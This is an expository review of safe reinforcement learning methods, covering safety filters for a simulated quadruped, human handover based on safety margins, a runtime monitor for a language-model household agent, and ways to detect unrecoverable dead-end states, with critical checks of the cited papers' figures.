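The paper uses h for both a network's raw output and the probability it represents, and this example treats it as a probability. The condition allows predicted safety to fall from 0.9 to 0.7 on the next step, then to 0.6, then to 0.55. It can approach 0.5 but never cross it. If it is already below 0.5, it must rise, for instance from 0.3 to at least 0.4. Control engineers call a function that satisfies this kind of condition a control barrier function.

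Suppose the policy proposes an action that would take predicted safety from 0.9 to 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would let it pass, but here it is 0.1 short of the required 0.7. The program works out how predicted safety responds to small changes in the action, treats that relationship as a straight line, and makes the smallest change that closes the gap:

u* = u + d · a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

u is the proposed action, d is the shortfall, a is the gradient (the change in predicted safety per unit change in each part of the action), σ is the disagreement between the networks, and λ is set to 1,000. If the action is a single number, a is 0.5 and the networks agree, the action changes by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

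The σ term weakens the correction when the networks disagree, which works against the pessimistic average. With λ at 1,000, the term has little effect unless the action barely changes predicted safety. If a were 0.005, closing the gap would take a change of 20 units, probably far more than the motors allow. A disagreement of 0.17 would reduce the correction to about 9 units.

The straight-line approximation is less accurate for large corrections, and a policy that relies on the filter for safety will need many large corrections. Ju and colleagues therefore train the policy with an added anticipation loss, which is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered one. The policy gradually learns to propose actions that need less correction.

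### Noise, pushes and uneven ground

Ju and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on a four-legged robot called the Unitree Go2, and they name real-world data as a next step. They trained the critic on flat ground. In the tests, the robot walked on flat and uneven ground while the researchers either added random noise to its actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range, or disturbed its body and joints twice as strongly as in training. They compared the robot with no filter, with an existing filter that looks one step ahead, and with the new filter.

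The unfiltered robot's success rate collapsed under action noise, even when the noise was infrequent. Both filters kept the rate much higher, and the new filter did best, especially when noise was frequent. Pushes reduced success more gradually in all three versions, but the ranking was the same. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best overall results.

The action-noise test probably favours filters. The noise is meant to imitate a bad policy, so the filter apparently receives the noisy action and can correct it. Noise added after the filter, as from a faulty motor, would be harder to handle. The pushes are a fairer test, since a filter cannot prevent them.

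The researchers also tried a critic that scores only states and uses the simulator's standard physics model to predict where an action leads. When the robot's real behaviour differed from the model, this version made needless corrections. In one run, it predicted that safety would drop to about 0.5, but the actual next states scored close to 1. The version that scores actions directly performed better when the robot was pushed, but worse under very frequent action noise.

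The comparison with SafeFall, the fall predictor for humanoid robots, is harder to interpret. The receding-horizon critic missed fewer unsafe episodes than SafeFall on both flat and uneven ground, but raised more false alarms. On uneven ground, it missed 18% of unsafe episodes, against 25% for SafeFall, and raised false alarms in 6% of safe episodes, against 1%. (The paper calls missed failures "false positives".) On flat ground, the critic's warnings came an average of 30 steps before a fall. If it used the recommended 25-step horizon, that is earlier than it was trained to predict, and some of those warnings would count as false alarms by its own labels even though a fall followed.

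The published accuracy figures don't fit the error rates either. On flat ground, the critic reportedly missed 8% of unsafe episodes and misjudged 7% of safe ones, so its accuracy should be above 90% whatever the mix of episodes, but the paper gives 62%. At least one of these measures must be defined differently from how the text describes it.

A more useful comparison put each predictor inside the same filter. The two did about equally well under action noise, but the receding-horizon critic did better with pushes, particularly on uneven ground. SafeFall was designed to switch to a protective way of falling, so it doesn't need to identify which small change in an action would help.

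Eisele and colleagues train a network to learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions directly. For each state, the network outputs a direction and an offset that divide the possible actions in two, and the program replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one. For example, if the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the network might allow only values of at least 0.5. Training rewards the network for avoiding failure and penalises it for forbidding too much. Without that penalty, the method still prevented failures in a Cart-Pole task, but the agent earned less reward.

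Because uncertainty also counts as failure, the filter keeps the agent in familiar states, and the set of familiar states grows as the agent collects data. On Cart-Pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods tested, not counting failures during the initial data collection. No Cart-Pole training run had more than one failure. The walker performed well from the start but stopped improving, which suggests that the set of familiar states grows too slowly when the state has many dimensions.

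### Resemblance to past danger

A filter that checks every action can be too restrictive in places where nothing can go wrong. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found an extreme case when an earlier method was used in small grid worlds with lava. The method rates actions using experience from related tasks and usually replaces any action rated below average. Nearly every state has such an action, even if all its actions are harmless, so the agent stayed near the start and never reached the goal.

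Doan and colleagues check the state before they check the action. A network turns the image of the grid into 50 numbers, the coordinates of a point. Training pulls two points together if both states are safe or both are unsafe, and pushes them apart otherwise. "Unsafe" includes any state from which one action can lead into lava. The program stores up to 100 points from dangerous situations the agent has experienced. In a new state, it calculates the average distance from the current point to ten of the stored ones, and checks the action only if that average is below 2.5.

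With this extra check, the agent explored the whole grid and earned more reward than the other methods on two of three maps. It stepped into lava more often than the overcautious agent but much less often than agents without a filter. Each method had only three training runs, and the rewards varied widely on two of the maps.

The learned distance measures how closely a state resembles those where something went wrong before, and it has no fixed relation to the number of steps to failure. Training pulls all safe states together, whether they are two steps from lava or twenty, so it tends to erase the difference between them. A low distance is enough to trigger a second check, but not to estimate how much time the agent has.

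Averaging could also hide a danger. If half the stored points represented lava and the other half a different hazard ten units away, a state identical to the lava examples would be five units from the stored points on average, so the program would treat it as safe. Training is meant to prevent this by pulling all unsafe states together, but that may not work for a hazard that was absent from the training data. Using the distance to the nearest stored point would be more cautious.

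### Handing over to a person

When a filter can't find a good action, the program can ask a person to take over. One person may supervise several machines, so the difficulty is deciding when to call. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) base the decision on a safety margin. This is the number of random actions an agent could take from now before its expected reward dropped by more than a set tolerance.

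To measure how critical a moment in a game is, a program saves the game at that moment, replaces the next n actions with random ones, lets the agent play on, and averages the loss of reward over many repeats. This is too slow for live use, so the researchers instead use the gap between the network's ratings of the best and worst available actions, which is quick to compute. From 1,000 sampled moments, they estimate the loss that 95% of cases stay below, for each size of gap and for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If that loss is 0.3 for one random action, 0.6 for two and 1.4 for four, and the tolerance is 1, the safety margin is two random actions.

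Grushin and colleagues tested this on the Atari games Pong and Beamrider with two kinds of agent, APE-X and A3C. The actual loss stayed below the estimated limit in 93% to 100% of the 200 moments set aside for testing, depending on the game, the agent and n. The target was 95%, so the statistical part of the method worked well.

Whether a small margin predicts failure is a separate question. The table shows the average margins in 100 games of Beamrider, with a tolerance of 1.

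| Agent | One step before losing | Two steps before | Four steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| A3C | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

Four steps before a loss, A3C's margin was well below its usual level, but APE-X's was almost normal. The most critical 5% of moments, as ranked by the gap between ratings, immediately preceded 47% of A3C's losses and 22% of APE-X's. Choosing moments at random would give about 5%, so the ranking is clearly better than chance at identifying the moments before a loss.

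Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half (47%) of A3C's losses. That seems optimistic, because the figure refers to the moment just before the loss, when a person would have only a fraction of a second to react. They did not test the method with human supervisors or outside a simulator.

A safety margin also differs from T, the number of steps to failure under the agent's own policy. A good driver on a narrow mountain road may have a margin of one action and an infinite T. The car ten metres from a wall can no longer stop, so random actions may not make the outcome any worse, and its true margin could be large even though T is at most six. The quick substitute often gives a small margin in such cases because the network has learned that similar situations are critical. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definition of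 the margin.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have started to apply the same idea to agents that run on language models. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) monitor a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In their main example, the robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and says which combinations are unsafe. The program then counts how often each combination was followed by each of the others in 30 recorded runs, and uses these counts to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe combination from its current one.

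If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt and lets it choose again. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
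| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also reduced completed tasks by more than 80%. Warning the agent gave a better balance than stopping it, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping below 0.5. A language model can use a warning in a way a conventional robot controller cannot, because the warning can include a written description of which rule is at risk.

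Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a violation. At 0.7, one warning came 23.9 seconds before the collision instead of 0.34, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. Warning times mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would have the longest ones.

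The household monitor estimates whether a failure will ever happen, so it can't distinguish a stove that needs attention now from one that can wait. It could also use the recorded transitions to calculate the chance of failure within any given number of steps. Both estimates assume that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to the future, which is doubtful for a language-model agent because its next action may depend on an instruction from much earlier in the conversation. Thirty runs are also too few for the formal guarantee, which would need between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks.

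## Whose behaviour, and how long a future, should the estimate describe?

A robot stands on a long ledge three cells wide, with a wall on one side and a cliff on the other. It is in the cell next to the cliff. If its policy is to walk along the ledge, it never falls, and T, the number of steps to failure, is infinite. If its policy is to step towards the cliff, T is 1. If it picks one of the four directions at random at each step, its chance of falling is 25% on the first step, about 50% within four steps, and 93% within 40. On average it lasts 12 steps.

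A network that receives only the state gives the same output for all three robots. That output depends on whose episodes supply the training labels. The designer therefore has to choose whether the estimate should describe the behaviour of the current policy, of all the policies the agent has used so far, or of the safest policy available.

### Current, past or safest?

An estimate for the current policy forecasts what will happen if nobody interferes. An engineer needs this forecast to decide whether a robot is ready for use, and a supervisor needs it to know when to step in. But only the current policy's episodes count as evidence, and each policy update makes older episodes a little less relevant. Mani and colleagues point out that collecting enough new episodes to cover the state space would be slow and unsafe, and infeasible for algorithms that update the policy at every step.

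An estimate from all past episodes uses much more data and changes slowly, but it may not describe any policy. Suppose the record contains 100 visits to the outer cell, 30 by an early random policy and 70 by a later careful one. A network that perfectly fits this record predicts a 28% chance of falling within 40 steps. The true chance is 93% for the random policy and zero for the careful one.

The mixture can also be more uneven than the training history suggests, because each policy counts in proportion to how often it visits a given cell. If the careful policy keeps to the wall, it never enters the outer cell, so the network will keep predicting a 93% risk there long after the robot has stopped walking at random.

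An estimate for the safest policy shows whether the agent can still avoid failure. A robot on the ledge can still avoid falling even when it is about to step off, so this estimate is a poor forecast of what the robot will do. The estimate suits a safety filter, which can take over from the agent's own policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) explains what can go wrong when a filter judges states by the task policy instead of the safest policy. A dead end is a state from which the agent will fail whatever it does. The paper assumes that this failure happens within a fixed number of steps. If that number is 30 and γ is 0.99, the safest policy's discounted chance of failure, E[γᵀ], is at least 0.74 in every dead end. In a deterministic system it is 0 in every other state, so any threshold between 0 and 0.74 separates dead ends from other states.

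The task policy's estimate has no such gap. For the random walker, E[γᵀ] is 0.90 in the outer cell, 0.83 in the middle and 0.80 by the wall. All three values exceed 0.74, so a filter with that threshold would treat the entire ledge as a dead end, although a careful robot could stay there forever. If the filter then kept the robot off the ledge, the task policy would never get the practice that might lower the estimate.

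### A buffer of recent experience

Mani and colleagues compromised by training their steps-to-cost model on a buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, new episodes replace the oldest ones. This gives the model more data than the current policy alone could supply, while limiting how far the behaviour in the buffer can differ from the agent's present behaviour.

On the ledge, the random walker's falls would eventually leave the buffer, and the predicted risk would drop to match the careful policy's. But the network might then forget the cliff, which Lipton and colleagues meant their separate danger list to prevent.

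Mani and colleagues compared three versions of the extra input that they give to the policy:

| Extra input | Behaviour it describes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One number, the expected likelihood of failure | Current policy | No improvement |
| Distribution over steps to failure | Current policy | Some improvement |
| Distribution over steps to failure | Recent policies | Largest improvement |

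The first two rows differ mainly in the form of the estimate, and the last two in which policies' episodes it is based on. According to Mani and colleagues, using recent policies works better because their episodes cover more of the state space and the estimate fluctuates less when the policy changes.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither implies that the estimate should describe a mixture of policies. The model in the last row also had more data. A model of the current policy trained on as many episodes might have done as well or better, although collecting them would have meant more failures. The comparison did not include an estimate for the safest policy.

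### Does the risk belong to the state?

Mani and colleagues call their representation "state-centric". They give the example of driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which they describe as inherently unsafe, "independent of the specific policy the agent follows".

This is partly right, because the riskier states are the same under many policies. The random walker lasts 12 steps on average from the outer cell, 20 from the middle and 24 from the cell by the wall. A robot that moved at random only half the time would last longer from every cell, but the order would probably stay the same. This similarity would help explain why a steps-to-cost model from one task was useful to a new policy in another.

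The numbers do depend on the policy, though, and sometimes the order of the states does too. The island robot that always moves right is further from failure at B, right beside the water, than at A. A car in the wrong lane may be overtaking on an empty road, with a driver who will return in good time. The limited buffer is also hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the estimate is independent of the policy, because Mani and colleagues discard old episodes to keep the representation relevant to the current policy.

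The smallest and largest T that any policy could produce are properties of the state alone. In the outer cell of the ledge, they are 1 and infinity. The smallest shows how soon things could go wrong, and the largest shows whether the agent can still prevent it. Lipton and colleagues define danger by the smallest T, but they train their fear model on what the agent actually did. When a robot walks safely along the edge, the states it visits are therefore added to the list of safe states, even though they are dangerous by that definition.

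Another way to remove the dependence is to fix the behaviour in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does this for agents that choose between options, which are complete behaviours such as walking to a particular door. Its critic estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it starts a given option in a given state. The higher-level policy that picks the options affects only which combinations of state and option occur in the data, so the critic can train on episodes from any such policy, including earlier versions of the current one.

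### How far ahead to look

The designer also has to choose a horizon. Lipton and colleagues call theirs the fear radius, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. They found that their intrinsic fear penalty did not seem to help when the radius was too small, since it then applied only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable.

The moving car from the first section shows how this happens. It travels two metres per step and needs 25 metres to stop. With a radius of 5, the fear model learns to detect the last five states before the crash, which are 2 to 10 metres from the wall. With a radius of 12, it covers states up to 24 metres away. At both radii, all the states are too close to the wall for the car to stop. With a radius of 20, the model covers states up to 40 metres away, and eight of the 20 leave enough room to stop.

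A short radius adds little to the penalty for the crash itself. Penalizing doomed states could help in principle, since Q-learning should carry that penalty back to earlier states, but it should carry the crash penalty back in the same way.

The right radius depends on how early the agent has to react. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 56 metres to stop, and a radius of 20 includes only two states from which it can still stop. In Lipton and colleagues' Adventure Seeker, each action moves the player directly up or down the hill, so the player has no momentum to overcome. A radius of 5 was enough there, but Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20 to give earlier warning.

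Mani and colleagues varied the horizon of their steps-to-cost model in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using bins of two steps each. As the horizon grew, success rose and cost fell until both levelled off at around 50 steps. (The paper calls this a "bin size" of 50, but the experiment varied the horizon.) Beyond 50, performance fell slightly, and they suggest the larger number of inputs may be the cause. A horizon of 50 steps adds 25 numbers to the policy's input, and a horizon of 80 adds 40.

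A second experiment fixed the horizon at 40 and varied the bin size. Smaller bins gave better success and lower cost, even though going from bins of four steps to bins of two doubles the number of inputs from 10 to 20. The number of inputs therefore probably doesn't fully explain the decline at long horizons. Perhaps extra detail about the next few steps is worth more than a longer view. If so, it would make sense to use narrow bins for the near future and wide ones for the distant future. The main experiments used bins of four, so they may slightly understate what the method can do.

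Ju and colleagues found a clearer cost to looking too far ahead. In their tests of the four-legged robot, a horizon of 50 steps tended to do worse than the recommended 25 (half a second), especially when the pushes were strong and the ground was uneven. (The list of settings in the appendix gives a horizon of 5, which is hard to square with the main text or with warnings that came 25 to 30 steps before a fall.)

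Their explanation is that long horizons are harder to learn and make the filter too cautious. A longer horizon makes the labels noisier because more of what happens within it does not depend on the present state. Suppose that at every step a push has a 1% chance of knocking the robot over, however well it is standing. About 22% of perfectly balanced states would then be labelled "unsafe" with a horizon of 25 steps, and about 40% with a horizon of 50.

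Ignoring how Ju and colleagues weight and sample their examples, an accurate critic would then estimate a balanced robot's chance of staying safe at 78% over 25 steps, but only 60% over 50. Because 60% is close to the filter's threshold of 50% and the critic tends to underestimate safety, the filter might intervene almost constantly with the longer horizon. These interventions can reduce the robot's reward and success rate.

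The two studies' findings about the best number of steps are compatible, because their steps differ in length and their methods use the estimate differently. The walking robot acts 50 times a second, so its 25 steps cover half a second, which is only five steps for a car that acts ten times a second. A policy that receives an estimate about the distant future as an input can learn to ignore it, but not a filter that changes its actions.

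### A long track with no exit

Mani and colleagues concede that their model would rate the entrance to the one-way track as safe, and even a longer horizon would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a robot can only move forwards along a track that ends in a pit after 100 steps. Another pit lies elsewhere, on open ground. Under its current policy, the robot would walk straight into this second pit, but it could turn away at any time. The table compares four positions, with a safety horizon of 40 steps.

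| Position | Hindsight label | T under the current policy | Largest possible T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 100 steps from the pit | 40 ("safe") | 100 | 100 |
| Track, 10 steps from the pit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Open ground, 100 steps from the pit | 40 ("safe") | 100 | infinite |
| Open ground, 10 steps from the pit | 10 | 10 | infinite |

The hindsight label rates the robot on open ground ten steps from the pit as in more danger than the robot at the start of the track, although only the robot on the track can no longer avoid the pit. A horizon of more than 100 steps would remove the misleading "safe" label, but the hindsight label still could not distinguish the track from open ground. Nor could the smallest possible T, because it is the same in both places.

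Only the largest possible T makes the distinction, because it is finite exactly when no policy can prevent the failure, at least if each action has only one possible result. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the system will become unsafe within k steps whatever the agent does. The smallest such k is the largest possible T, so the start of the track is 100-irrecoverable.

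Some methods assume that there are no very long tracks. The penalty formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, for example, relies on a fixed limit on the delay before failure. A perfect planner that looked ahead as far as that limit could avoid the track as well as the pit.

Yang and colleagues illustrate a shorter view with an emergency-braking example, in which a controller plans five steps ahead without requiring the plan to end in a safe position. It makes progress at first because its plans are too short to include the later danger. By the fourth step it is doing everything it can to avoid a violation, but it is too late for any action to prevent one.

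### Learning the largest count

The decay function from an earlier section, F = γᵀ, has a version for the safest policy. Yang and colleagues obtain it by adding a minimum over actions to the update:

F*(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · min over actions of F*(s′)

As before, c(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. The minimum selects the action that postpones failure the longest, so F* is γ^T for the largest possible T. With γ = 0.99, F* is 0.37 at the start of the track and 0 anywhere on the open ground outside the pit.

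The program can learn F* from single moves made by any policy, because the effect of an action in a given state doesn't depend on which policy chose it. A hindsight count depends on everything the agent did afterwards, so it goes out of date when the policy changes. Old data is therefore much less of a problem for F* than for a steps-to-cost model.

However, the program also needs information about actions the agent has seldom tried. The minimum selects the lowest estimate, even if it is low by mistake. If the network wrongly rates an untried action halfway along the track as an escape, that state will look safe, and bootstrapping will carry the error back to the start. Trying the action would correct the estimate, but by then the robot is already on the track. The program also needs at least one record of what happens at the end.

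As with F, the discount limits how far ahead the estimate reaches. With γ = 0.99, F* for a track of 1,000 steps would be 0.00004, which a network could hardly distinguish from zero.

When actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the program can't check every action to find the least harmful one. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second network, called a backup actor, to propose that action and uses the proposal in the update. A large store of past moves keeps examples from near the safety boundary available as the task policy changes.

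Delayed and unavoidable failure also occurs in medicine, where treatment may continue for some time after a patient can no longer recover. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses two networks to look for these dead ends in recorded data. One estimates the risk of a dead end and the other estimates the chance of rescue, and a state is flagged when both values cross their thresholds. The paper first tests the idea in a small grid world, where an agent in a dead end wanders for a random number of steps before it dies. Even there, with a table instead of a neural network, learning errors caused one value to give a false alarm in one corner and the two-threshold test to miss some real dead ends.

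### Looking for a way out

Showing that a state is safe is easier than showing that it is a dead end, because finding one policy that never fails from that state is enough to show that failure is avoidable, while proving a dead end requires ruling out every policy. Yang and colleagues prove that the states from which a given policy stays safe always lie within the set of states from which some policy can stay safe. In their braking task, the set of states from which the trained policy stays safe grows as training improves that policy.

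*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses this asymmetry. It starts from a small base set, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe, and trains a backup policy to return there. A state counts as recoverable if the backup policy, simulated from that state, reaches the base set within a time limit without violating a constraint.

Even with a limit of 40 steps, this test would reject the start of the one-way track, because a robot starting there would not reach the base set in time. A hindsight label with the same horizon would mark that state as safe, because the robot would still be unharmed after 40 steps. The recoverability test will also reject some safe states, such as one from which the robot needs 41 steps to return, but this error is on the cautious side.

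To train the backup policy, the program gives a state the value βᴺ if the policy safely reaches the base set in N steps, and 0 if it never does, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. The formula resembles the decay function, but N counts steps to safety, so a high value is good. Maximising this value trains the policy to return as quickly as possible, so it can reach the base set within the time limit from more states.

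In one experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a loop that rose above a three-metre ceiling it was not allowed to cross. A hand-designed backup controller could recover from 60% of the states relevant to the task, and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. In a lane-keeping task with a longer time limit, the learned controller's recoverable set covered 98.18% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section the researchers checked. These guarantees require a known model of the system's dynamics and a certified base set, so they would not apply directly to a robot that has to learn how its surroundings behave.

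*RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy together. The task policy may act as long as the backup policy would be likely enough to keep the agent safe from there. An earlier method, Recovery RL, uses a critic that evaluates its task and recovery policies in combination, so a risky task policy can lead the critic to rate a recoverable state as dangerous. In RECREG, the region where the task policy may act depends only on the backup policy and expands as that policy improves.

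A learned backup policy may be far from the safest one possible. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery policies from states that a trained task policy had actually reached. Recovery succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, but only 70% to 91% of the time on the four-legged Ant. Two earlier recovery methods failed on Ant, with at least 38,000 falls each. The paper attributes their failure to a cycle in which the agent keeps entering unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the agent never learns to avoid those states by itself.

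A filter that treated Ant's recovery policy as always successful would let the robot into states from which roughly one recovery in ten, or even three in ten, fails. To avoid this, the program could estimate T for the recovery policy from that policy's own attempts, including the failed ones. It would then need a new estimate when the recovery policy changed, but not when the task policy did.
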